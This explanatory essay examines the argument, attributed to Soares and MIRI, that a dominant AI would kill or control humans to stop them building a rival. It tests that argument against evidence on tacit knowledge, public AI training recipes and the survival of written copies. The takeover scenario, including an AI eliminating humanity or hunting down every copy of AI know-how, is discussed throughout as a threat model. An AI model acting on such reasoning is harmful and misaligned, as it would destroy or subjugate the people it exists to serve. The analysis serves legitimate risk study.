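# Why knowledge of how to build AI cannot be erased once it is widespread

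## The argument and the terms it depends on

Some writers argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) that had taken control of the world would have a reason to remove humans or keep them under control, even if it had nothing against them. Humans built it, so they could build another, which might compete with it. Nobody can delete the know-how, because it is in papers, code, textbooks, downloadable models and the heads of a great many trained people. A rival remains possible as long as those people are alive and free to act.

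Nate Soares makes this argument in his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. He considers a superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking) that is completely indifferent to humanity. People alone might stand no chance against it, but people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which could be a real problem for the first. MIRI's *The Problem*, a summary of its case, includes the same argument under the heading of competition for control, and adds that an AI with an easy way to permanently eliminate every rival would probably take it.

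The argument about rivals is one of several in both texts. Soares first argues that an indifferent AI would use the energy in sunlight and in the biosphere for its own ends, and that people would not survive this. This argument about resources does not depend on the one about rivals. The argument about rivals differs from the others because it rests on a claim about knowledge that we can check against history: once enough people know how to do something, the world cannot go back to not knowing it. People have disputed the same claim about nuclear weapons for decades.

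### The argument in four steps

1. A dominant AI would want to prevent rivals.
2. Nothing can erase the knowledge of how to build AI while the people who carry it remain.
3. People who keep the knowledge can regain everything else they need.
4. So lasting prevention requires removing people or controlling them.

A dominant AI is one that no person, government or other machine can overrule. A rival AI is a new one that humans build and that could threaten the dominant AI's position. An AI can be said to "want" something without having feelings about it. MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, as a chess program keeps playing towards a win whatever its opponent does. If "wants" has this meaning, the first premise is plausible enough, since a second system with different goals would be an obstacle. But an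 AI might have goals that a rival would not disturb, or might gain more by bargaining with a rival than by fighting it. We can still accept the first premise for the sake of argument, since the evidence bears on the premises about knowledge.

Those two premises seem stronger together than they are because the word "knowledge" changes meaning between them. A reader who agrees that nothing can erase the knowledge of how to build AI is probably picturing documents, with copies on millions of disks. When the same reader agrees that people with the knowledge could start again, they are probably picturing experienced engineers. Documents are hard to destroy, but it is unclear how much they would help someone who has never done the work. Experienced engineers could start again, but their skills fade without practice and are lost when they die. The argument works only if the same body of knowledge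 is both durable and sufficient for starting again.

The conclusion also covers two very different outcomes. Removing people means their deaths. Controlling them could mean total surveillance, or it could mean billions of people living fairly ordinary lives under a ban on one kind of engineering. The premises do not determine which of these would happen. Soares thinks removal would be easier than monitoring, while some people who replied to the post think control would take a superintelligence almost no resources. The durability of knowledge does not settle that dispute.

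The argument also depends on which people could learn to build AI. If a newcomer could learn from written sources alone, nearly every literate adult is a potential builder. If learning takes years of working beside someone who already knows how, the group is much smaller, and a dominant AI would mostly have to worry about experts training newcomers.

### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers arrive at those numbers. They begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the network is useless.

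The developers collect data, which for a language model means an enormous body of text. They write a training program that feeds the data through the network, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error a little. The program repeats this a vast number of times, which involves so much arithmetic that it takes many specialised chips working together, and the electricity to run them. This computation, called a training run, produces the final set of weights. Further rounds of training turn the raw model into a usable product. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from this later stage and from letting models do more computation when someone uses them.

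Building a leading AI system, or frontier model, from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, skilled labour and computing.

Developers set up the conditions under which a model's abilities form, rather than writing the abilities in by hand, so judgement about those conditions is valuable. The finished weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. Some developers publish their weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall these open-weight models once they are released. Someone who downloads one can run and adapt it without knowing how to train its successor. The argument about rivals depends mostly on knowing how to build an AI rather than on having one.

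### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store and transfer by impersonal means. Examples include papers, code, diagrams and manuals. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice or from each other and cannot fully write down.

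The second term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known line, from *The Tacit Dimension*, is "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example, from Polanyi (1962), *Tacit Knowing*, is a cyclist who keeps their balance without being able to say how, and who may even hold an entirely wrong theory of how. Polanyi explains that the cyclist attends to the ride and merely relies on the many small movements that make it up. A cyclist who switched all their attention to the movements could no longer ride. Similarly, a textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but a medical student can't use the list until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

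However carefully a teacher explains a skill, the pupil has to learn part of it alone. Polanyi concedes that motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill. But the cyclist could ride before the study, and a learner who has mastered every movement still has to find the knack of combining them.

Polanyi goes further and holds that all understanding is ultimately tacit. That definition is too broad for the argument about AI. If even reading a recipe is partly tacit, the word no longer separates knowledge the world might lose from knowledge it will certainly keep. The argument depends on a narrower class of skills, those that few people have and that take a long time to learn. Polanyi also had a political motive. Michael Aaron Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that pointing to a kind of knowledge too personal for any state to possess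 helped Polanyi in a dispute over state planning of science.

### The laser that nobody built from the literature

Better evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the British sociologist Harry Collins traced how the TEA laser spread between laboratories. This is a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, which physicists had found hard to achieve because the electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. The laser was fairly small and inexpensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could put together another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later interviewed people at the five North American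 laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was a considerable literature by then. Apart from the Canadian inventors, the laboratories learned through contact with one that could already build the laser, by visits, telephone calls or people moving between them. The first visit often failed, and the visitors had to go back. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

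Some of this was plain secrecy. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing but never enough to let anyone else do it. In the more interesting cases, the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (roughly, how strongly it resists changes in current). People then thought this detail insignificant, and a Canadian scientist spotted it only through previous experience. The experts also overestimated how precise the electrodes had to be. The source laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers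 worked.

Collins qualifies this claim. The field was new and experimental, so unwritten skill was unusually easy to find there. People can also reinvent a device without reading about it, and a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with one version of the device. Later articles were also more detailed. One included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university set out to build a laser from it, but began by telephoning the authors.

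The result may also apply less well to AI, because each laboratory had to build its own laser, whereas a program can be copied exactly. Machine learning might therefore depend less on unwritten skill than laser building does, or the skill might only shift to deciding what to run and working out why a run went wrong.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) later defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not yet set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The definition includes tricks that a laboratory keeps to itself and details, like the transformer, whose importance nobody has noticed. People can write these down once they choose to or once they notice them. Other tacit knowledge, such as the ability to speak one's native language in well-formed phrases, passes only through long immersion, and Collins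 leaves open whether anyone will ever spell it out.

Dennis uses PCR, a technique for copying DNA, to show how the boundary moves. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Now laboratories buy a machine. This is black-boxing, which means building a skill into a machine or program that others can use without having the skill. The technique spreads much further that way, but its users come to depend on whoever can still make the machine.

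People can lose knowledge they have not moved across that boundary. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Spinardi, MacKenzie argues that, short of a social catastrophe, explicit knowledge cannot disappear once it is widely available and stored, whereas skills decay without practice and die out if no new generation learns them. The loss may not be permanent. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age craft of flint knapping, but they had no adequate instructions to copy and had to work it out again, so it is hard to tell whether they have the old skill or a new one that produces similar flints. Uninvention is the loss of the practical ability to make something, so that people would have to reinvent it rather than simply copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this possibility for nuclear weapons.

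### Knowing the idea, having the skill, having the capacity

Bread shows the difference between an idea, a skill and a capacity. Nearly everyone in a town has the idea, because they know that bread exists and that it comes from flour, water, yeast and a hot oven. A few people have the skill to bake a good loaf every morning. The town has the capacity only if one of those people also has flour, fuel, a working oven and nobody stopping them. If the oven collapses, the baker keeps the skill, but the town has no bread until the oven is rebuilt. If the baker moves away without having trained anyone, the oven and the recipe book remain, but the bread is bad for some months while somebody learns. The idea survives in both cases, since people still know that bread can be made.

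Knowing that something is possible is itself useful. A physicist told Collins that starting a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it does. The builders of the first atomic bomb had to find out whether one could work at all, but as Dennis observes, anyone trying today already knows that it can. For AI, the equivalent knowledge is that a big enough network, given enough data and chips, becomes capable across a wide range of tasks. Hundreds of millions of people have seen the result.

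The capacity to build AI is the combination of knowledge, chips, electricity, data, organisation and freedom to act that lets people train a capable model. Rebuild time is how long people would need to regain a lost capacity from what they still have. A group has a latent capacity for something if it has none now but could make it within a known time. A town with a baker but no oven has a latent capacity for bread, with a rebuild time of perhaps a week.

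The second premise, that nothing can erase the knowledge while its carriers remain, is most secure for the idea and for whatever people have written down, and least secure for skill, which can fade while all its carriers are alive and well. The third premise, that people who keep the knowledge can regain the rest, doesn't specify how long that would take. It might take one year or fifty. If a dominant AI grew stronger every month, a rival fifty years away might pose no threat to it, and the case for removing or controlling anyone to prevent such a rival would be weak.

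## What is written down about building AI

The argument about rivals depends on what someone could build from the documents alone, and on how many separate copies of them there are.

### How much there is

Computer scientists usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. The archive's *Article statistics for 2025* list 136,823 new computer science papers for that year, plus 15,395 filed under another subject and cross-listed in computer science. The monthly number of new papers rose from 8,432 in January to 13,732 in October. Only some of these papers are about machine learning.

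Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, used an automatic classifier on a large bibliographic database and found about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. The 2024 total is roughly two in five computer science publications, and it includes about 124,000 journal articles and about 13,000 publications classed as books. A newcomer needs very few of these. The textbook *Deep Learning*, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, is free to read online, and Stanford posts online the lectures and assignments from a course on building language models from scratch.

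A lot of AI code is also public. GitHub, the site where most programmers share their work, had 5.58 million AI projects in 2025, up from 1,549 in 2011. Most are personal experiments that attract little attention. Only 206,880, or just under 4%, have ten or more stars, which are roughly like bookmarks. The count leaves out Gitee and GitCode, where many Chinese researchers keep their code.

Developers share trained models on the site Hugging Face. Stanford HAI's quarterly figures add up to about 1.2 million new models in 2025, more than three times the number in 2023. By autumn 2026 the site held over three million public models, according to a Hugging Face report summarised on AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Open source*. The 200 most popular models in a given week account for about half of all downloads.

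Totals like these are some evidence that the knowledge is durable, because a technique explained in thousands of papers would survive the loss of most of them. But they give almost no indication of whether the documents are enough to build AI from, since even a million half-finished projects don't provide one working recipe.

### One recipe from start to finish

*nanochat* (2025), by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, is a complete recipe for turning raw text into a small chatbot, and it is short enough to read. An early version has 8,304 lines of code in 44 files. Together they take up about a third of a megabyte, less than most photographs on a phone. The user rents a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and starts a single script, which runs the other programs in order. In the spring 2026 version, this takes about two hours and costs about $48 at a rental price of $24 an hour.

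The script begins by downloading text. Others had already published cleaned collections of web pages, so Karpathy did not have to collect any himself. The project first used a collection from Hugging Face, and in March 2026 a contributor replaced it with one from Nvidia. A separate file documents how Karpathy cut the original collection into pieces of a convenient size.

A neural network works on numbers, so the next program builds a tokenizer, which splits text into short pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. Using a method called byte-pair encoding, the program starts with single bytes (roughly, single letters), joins the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, and repeats this until it has as many tokens as the user wants. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

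Another file defines the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in which each token can draw on information from the tokens before it. Someone normally has to judge how wide the layers should be, how fast to adjust the weights and how long to train. In a small case of black-boxing, Karpathy reduced these choices to one dial, the number of layers, and the program calculates the other settings from it. With 24 to 26 layers, the result roughly matches GPT-2, the model that OpenAI trained in 2019.

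Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing. The network learns to predict each next token, while a part of the program called the optimizer adjusts the weights. To see whether training is going well, the user watches how well the network predicts text that it has not trained on. The measure is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token)

Here B is the length of the unseen text in bytes, and p(token) is the probability the network gave each token that actually came next. A network that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Karpathy's January 2026 version scored 0.748, and the March version scored 0.719 after less training time.

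At this point the model can continue a piece of text, but it answers questions poorly. In post-training, one program trains it further on sample conversations, and another applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A small script also generates conversations that teach the model how to answer questions about its identity.

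Other programs test the trained model. After just under four hours of training, an early version of nanochat answered 32% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing would score 25%. It solved about 9% of the problems in a set of simple Python exercises and 5% in a set of school maths problems, and its maths score rose to 8% after reinforcement learning. Later versions are better, but Karpathy still compares a conversation with the spring 2026 model to talking to a kindergartener.

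Someone with $48 can reproduce roughly what a leading laboratory achieved seven years earlier. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours, which at $8 per chip-hour comes to about $43,000. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat could beat GPT-2's score for about $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some of the saving comes from better chips and some from knowledge. When nanochat switched to Nvidia's text collection, its training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02 on the same kind of machine. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects, lists a record of 1.65 hours by mid-March. People starting again from today's documents would not have to repeat the work of 2019, because the documents include the shortcuts.

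But the 44 files depend on outside software and data. They use PyTorch, a much larger software library, and the file listing the exact version of every outside package is 2,004 lines long. The text collections are on other people's servers. According to RepoPilot, parts of the code can also break when the chips or underlying software change. Someone with only Karpathy's files could learn a great deal about how to train a model but couldn't run the code.

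### Recipes for larger models

GPT-2 is far too weak to threaten a dominant AI, so it matters more how close the best public recipes come to producing a frontier model.

Several groups now publish everything they do to build their models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released *Olmo 3* (2025) with what it calls the entire model flow, so that outsiders can trace the model back to its training data. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models. These models store many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token, so they take much less computation to run than their size suggests.

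Marin, a project that develops its models in public, has trained models of similar size. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a training run that started in June 2025, when most of the team had left for the summer. One full-time research engineer kept it going, with advice from a few PhD students. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model was the best open-source base model (one that has not yet had post-training) at its release.

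Marin's newer model, Snowball, gives a better idea of how far public recipes are from the frontier. The team trained it on ten trillion tokens, and Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, writes that all the information needed to reproduce it is public, on GitHub and in the project's chat channels. Feuer puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are in turn about four months behind the closed models that companies run only on their own servers. The two lags cover different groups of models, so we can't simply add them, but they suggest that a competent team with enough chips and only the complete public recipes would end up a year or more behind the leading companies.

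The gap may already be narrower. Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, describes six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters, which lead or compete with strong open models of their size on tests of coding and of working as agents. The release includes the training data, logs, code and copies of the models from every stage of training. It also includes the pipelines that built the data, which Xing calls the part of development that open releases most rarely disclose. The pipelines produced about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text, written by other models for training. A page that accompanied the largest model in September 2026, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, still listed the data and training code as forthcoming, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to wait about two months for them.

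Better recipes also reduce the size of model that people need. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The two models may not be equal overall, but a fully documented model came close to a secret one from the same year on at least some tasks.

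### What the leading companies keep to themselves

Fully open projects are exceptions. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the architecture, training data, computing or training method. Other companies have also become less open. According to Stanford HAI, developers released about as many notable models with open-source training code as without any in 2020. In 2025, they released 80 of 95 notable models without training code and only four with open-source code. Companies produced 87 of the 95, and universities on their own produced one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most expensive models.

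Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal how its developers chose, cleaned and mixed its training text. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

The public record is also weak on post-training. Feuer writes that there is very little high-quality public data for reinforcement learning, and that the open software for it is immature compared with what the frontier companies use. Some newer laboratories buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams to build their own software. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from this later stage of training, which is the stage the public record covers least and probably the one where the companies have the greatest advantage.

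Because of this secrecy, a rival group that had to start again from public documents would begin some way behind the frontier. Secrecy also makes the most advanced knowledge easier to lose, because a method that one company keeps on its own servers exists in far fewer places than a published one. If the leading companies lost their files and their staff, people could still build AI from published methods, but they would have to rediscover what the companies knew. How long that would take depends partly on chips and partly on skills that no document records, public or private.

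### Downloadable models as a store of knowledge

An open-weight model is also a record of the field, because its training text includes papers, textbooks and code. To predict this text well, a model has to store much of what it contains. This makes the model something like a compressed library that can answer questions. It can explain an unfamiliar paper, write a training program on request and suggest why the program crashed.

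A language model loses much of the detail in its training text. Four of the K2-Horizon models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which is about 88 terabytes at four bytes per token, a typical figure for English. The largest model in the family has 375 billion parameters, which take up about 375 gigabytes at one byte each, less than half a percent of the size of the corpus. A model cannot keep everything word for word at that ratio. It tends to keep what many documents repeat, such as the structure of a transformer, and to lose or garble what appeared only once, such as the settings that fixed one team's failed run. Models also fill gaps with invented details that sound right. This is less dangerous in machine learning than in medicine, for example, because the reader can run the code and see whether the model's error falls.

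Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows that models can already do some of this work. The company let two AI agents compete on a public benchmark that involves training a small model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The agents could change only the optimizer, its schedule, the starting weights and some other settings. Over two weeks they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. The best human entry needed 2,990 steps, and the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930. This was a 2% improvement on one narrow task, but people had already worked hard to lower the record.

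The agents in that test used closed models, which their owners could switch off. Mozilla's four-month lag implies that open-weight models reached a similar level around September 2026, although this is inferred from general ability, not measured on the same benchmark. If that is roughly right, people have already downloaded models that can help train their successors.

Deleting a model from Hugging Face doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and those copies can run without contacting the model's maker. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped new releases, but it could not have removed copies people already had in other countries. Many models run on ordinary hardware. Willison has written about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open-weight model, on a laptop, and Mozilla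 describes a model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a farmer's phone with no signal.

A model can also answer follow-up questions, which a paper can't. Some builders of the TEA laser filled the gaps in the articles by asking questions over the telephone, and a downloaded model can answer some questions of that kind. But its knowledge of training comes mostly from what people wrote down, so it is a much better substitute for the literature than for an engineer who has run the experiment.

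### Whether every copy could be lost

The argument that written knowledge is indestructible usually relies on the number of copies. Suppose there are n copies of a document and each survives a disaster independently with probability p. The chance of losing them all is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 copies that each have a 0.1% chance of surviving, this is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045% (one in 22,000), even though almost every copy would be destroyed.

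If each of n copies has a probability p of surviving, the chance that none survives is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of surviving copies. If p is 0.1%, the chance that none survives is about 37% with 1,000 copies and about 0.005% with 10,000.

| Independent copies | Expected survivors | Chance that all are lost |
|---|---|---|
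| 20 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero |

The first row is closer to a secret method that one company keeps on a few servers and backups, and the last two are closer to a famous paper.

These figures assume that the copies are independent, but many are not. Suppose that 9,990 of the 10,000 copies are on three hosting services and ten are on private disks. If whatever destroys one copy on a service destroys all the others there, the 10,000 copies amount to only 13 independent ones, and the chance of losing everything rises from 0.0045% to 98.7%. A single event could also destroy every copy at once. If the chance of that is q, the overall chance of loss is q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ. With q at 1%, that is just over 1%, more than 200 times the original figure, and adding more copies of the same kind would hardly change it.

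Much of the record is stored in a few places. Most public AI code is on GitHub and most public models are on Hugging Face. A fork, which is a personal copy of a GitHub project, is stored on the same company's servers as the original, so a thousand forks may be no safer than one. Nanochat has many forks, and all of them depend on text collections that the user has to download from elsewhere.

Many copies still exist outside these services. A programmer who downloads a GitHub project in the normal way gets its full history along with the current files. At least one Chinese code-hosting site has its own copy of nanochat. The archive's *Monthly Downloads* page lists 3.37 billion downloads through August 2025, with a warning that the figure is only an attempt to count real readers. That is about a thousand downloads per paper, across all subjects. If people have kept one in a hundred of them,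 the average paper has about ten private copies, and well-known papers have far more.

The size of a file affects how many people keep it. Karpathy's program fits in an email, the largest K2-Horizon model fills much of an external drive, and the 88-terabyte corpus needs a rack of disks. Papers and code therefore probably have the most private copies, and the largest datasets the fewest. Data may be the easiest part of a complete recipe to lose, though people could gather much of it again as long as the web or a good archive of it exists.

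The basic techniques for building AI appear in many different documents. If every copy of the paper that introduced the transformer were lost, people could still learn how transformers work from textbooks, lecture notes and thousands of programs. How hard a technique is to erase depends on the number of places where someone could learn it. That number is very large for the basic methods, but it might be two or three for one team's unpublished data pipeline.

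The arithmetic also assumes that copies are lost by accident, but the argument about rivals involves an opponent that would want every copy gone. Such an opponent could attack the hosting services and the private disks together, which would lower p and make the losses correlated. To have an even chance of eliminating 10,000 scattered copies, it would still have to find and destroy each one with 99.993% reliability. Nobody has a list of where the private copies are, and some of them are printed books.

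## What people learn only by training models

Someone who had only the surviving papers and code could learn how a transformer works and how to start a training run, but would learn much less about what to do when the run goes wrong. People who train large models learn this on the job and write down only part of it.

### Keeping a large run alive

In late 2021 five engineers at Meta set out to train OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on about a thousand Nvidia A100 chips. They estimated that the run would take 33 days if nothing interrupted it. They later published the model and their logbook.

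The engineers at Meta had plenty of written advice, but it conflicted. Other language groups at Meta used one set of training settings, while Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had published different ones, and the engineers didn't know which were better. They started with Meta's own settings, and the model learned poorly. For the second attempt they raised weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, from 0.01 to 0.1, and the loss (the measure of error that training should reduce) stopped falling. For the third they moved several settings towards the ones published outside Meta, and then found a bug in the code that divides the work among the chips.

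The main run was unstable too. *OPT* (2022) reports that the loss sometimes diverged, meaning that it shot up and stayed up. The team could rescue the run by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. They also lowered the cap on the size of each adjustment from 1.0 to 0.3.

All of that is now written down, and anyone who sees the same symptom can look it up. Knowing when to step in is harder to write down, because some spikes in the loss pass without help. During the training of GLM-130B, a Chinese model from the same period, spikes became more and more frequent, and only some of them passed. Waiting a day for a spike that won't pass costs about $1.2 million on 16,000 H100 chips, at the $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy's rental price implies.

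Hardware caused even more interruptions. Over two months, Meta's engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and swapped out more than 100 servers, and they estimate that the run restarted automatically at least 70 more times. The chips did useful work only 52% to 59% of the time.

One broken chip can stop a whole training run because the chips exchange results at every step. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips, describes hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare servers in addition to the 60 in use and restarted from the latest saved copy of the model after each failure.

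The problem grows with the number of chips. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s, and the run broke down 419 times over 54 days. That is one failure per chip every five or six years, or one every three hours across all 16,000 chips. Hardware in the OPT run failed about once per chip every year and a half. At that rate, a 16,000-chip run would have stopped about every 50 minutes.

People have since built much of this skill into software. About a third of the restarts in the OPT run needed a person, while automation handled 99% of the failures in the Llama 3 run. By 2025 one research engineer could keep Marin's 32-billion-parameter run going through a summer. Other parts have become simple arithmetic. Suppose that saving a copy takes C minutes, that failures come every M minutes on average, and that the team saves every T minutes. Saving wastes a share C/T of the time, and each failure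 destroys about T/2 minutes of work, which wastes a share T/(2M). The total waste is smallest when

T = √(2CM)

If saving the model takes two minutes and training fails every three hours, the team should save about every 27 minutes, and it will still lose about 15% of its training time.

Argonne National Laboratory (2026), which runs some of the largest American supercomputers, now teaches this material to supercomputer users who may be new to language models. The lecturers describe their slides as lessons from real runs on the laboratory's machines. *Resources* (2024), a list of public logbooks, calls them one of the best ways to learn how to deal with instability. However, the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters, notes that teams rarely release complete logbooks.

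New machines also bring new faults. The Salamandra team worked on a cluster that had not yet entered normal service, and had to submit a new job after every interruption. People restarting AI development on unfamiliar or improvised hardware would probably face similar problems. The old logbooks would help them recognise kinds of failure, but they would have to find the particular causes themselves.

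### Choosing data and trusting small experiments

Developers choose their blend of training data mostly by trial. A team makes several blends of web pages, code, mathematics and other text, trains a small model on each, and compares the results. It then assumes the best blend for a small model is also the best for a large one.

Results from small experiments do not always hold at larger scale, and not only in experiments on data. One of the OPT engineers' talks, given at the @Scale engineering conference, covered this problem. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that some inventions, including the transformer, save more computing the larger the training run, so a small test would underrate them.

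An invented example shows how this misleads people. Method A starts with an error of 1.00, which falls by 10% each time the team uses ten times as much computing power. Method B starts at 1.10, but its error falls by 15% each time.

| Computing, relative to the first test | Error with A | Error with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

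A team that tests only at the two smallest sizes picks A, which does better at those sizes, and ends up with a worse large model. A careful team notices that B is catching up, but measurements are noisy, and the gap may not be closing. Researchers who have seen many such curves develop a sense of which ones to trust.

Teams without that sense can pay for more experiments. According to Epoch AI, leading companies use most of their computing for experiments rather than for the final training runs of the models they release. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, although they can copy much from others. Much of what these companies know is therefore what worked and what didn't.

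Published rules also go out of date. The Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, give the best ratio of training data to parameters. By 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes, recent models were using 20 times more data per parameter than that. Someone who had only the 2022 paper would plan a very different model from the ones people now build. They could correct the mistake with later reports if they knew which papers to believe.

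Collins, who studied the TEA laser, and Thorne argue that scientists learn which papers to take seriously through conversation in small, closed circles of experts. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises their argument. Language models can't currently take part in those conversations, though the philosopher Budding argues that they can acquire tacit knowledge, at least on one technical definition. If Collins and Thorne are right, people who lost the expert circles would have hundreds of thousands of papers and no quick way to rank them. They could still rank them slowly, because machine-learning researchers can check many claims by running the code.

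### How far a paper takes its reader

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, measured how much of a result people and AI agents can rebuild from its description. The agents, which are models that can write and run programs on their own, were asked to reproduce 20 prominent papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. They had to write all the code from scratch and could search the web, but could not look at the original code. The researchers then ran each agent's code on a fresh machine, and an AI judge graded it against a checklist written with one of the paper's authors. The checklists contain 8,316 items in all. Each item passes or fails, and the final score is a weighted average.

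Along with each paper, Starace and colleagues gave the agents a list of clarifications from its original authors, covering details the paper left unspecified. Without these, both people and agents would probably have done worse.

The human comparison involved eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. Three people tried each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with full data, the best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. The model led early on but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. On all 20 papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main set-up, at 21.0%. In a second set-up, which stopped agents from finishing early, o1 reached 24.4%.

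A score of 41% does not mean that the papers lacked the other 59% of the knowledge, because 48 hours was short. Starace and colleagues estimate that a replication takes an expert at least several days. People with more time seem to do better. In a 2019 effort, the researcher Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code. Some of the rest may have failed because their results were wrong.

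By 2026, agents had become much better at writing the code. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published scores for a version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it. Its open-weight model Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 88.8%. The year before, o1 had scored 43.4%.

Scores are much lower when the code also has to produce the right results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, ran the full test on all 20 papers. GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%, and the team's own system, built on the open-weight model GLM-5, scored 33.7%. Both scored below an expert given two days. The human score covers only three of the papers, but these were probably not unusually easy, since o1 did about as well on them as on all 20. Newer models may well have passed the human score. On a separate test based on machine-learning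 competitions, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 17% to 64% in 16 months.

A second test, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), asked AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with public code, data and weights. The best rate was 27% without the weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% without the code. None of the four models tested was among the strongest at the time.

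The agents failed on most papers even when they had everything they needed, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain the failures. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake was implementing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, the sort of habit a supervisor corrects in a new student.

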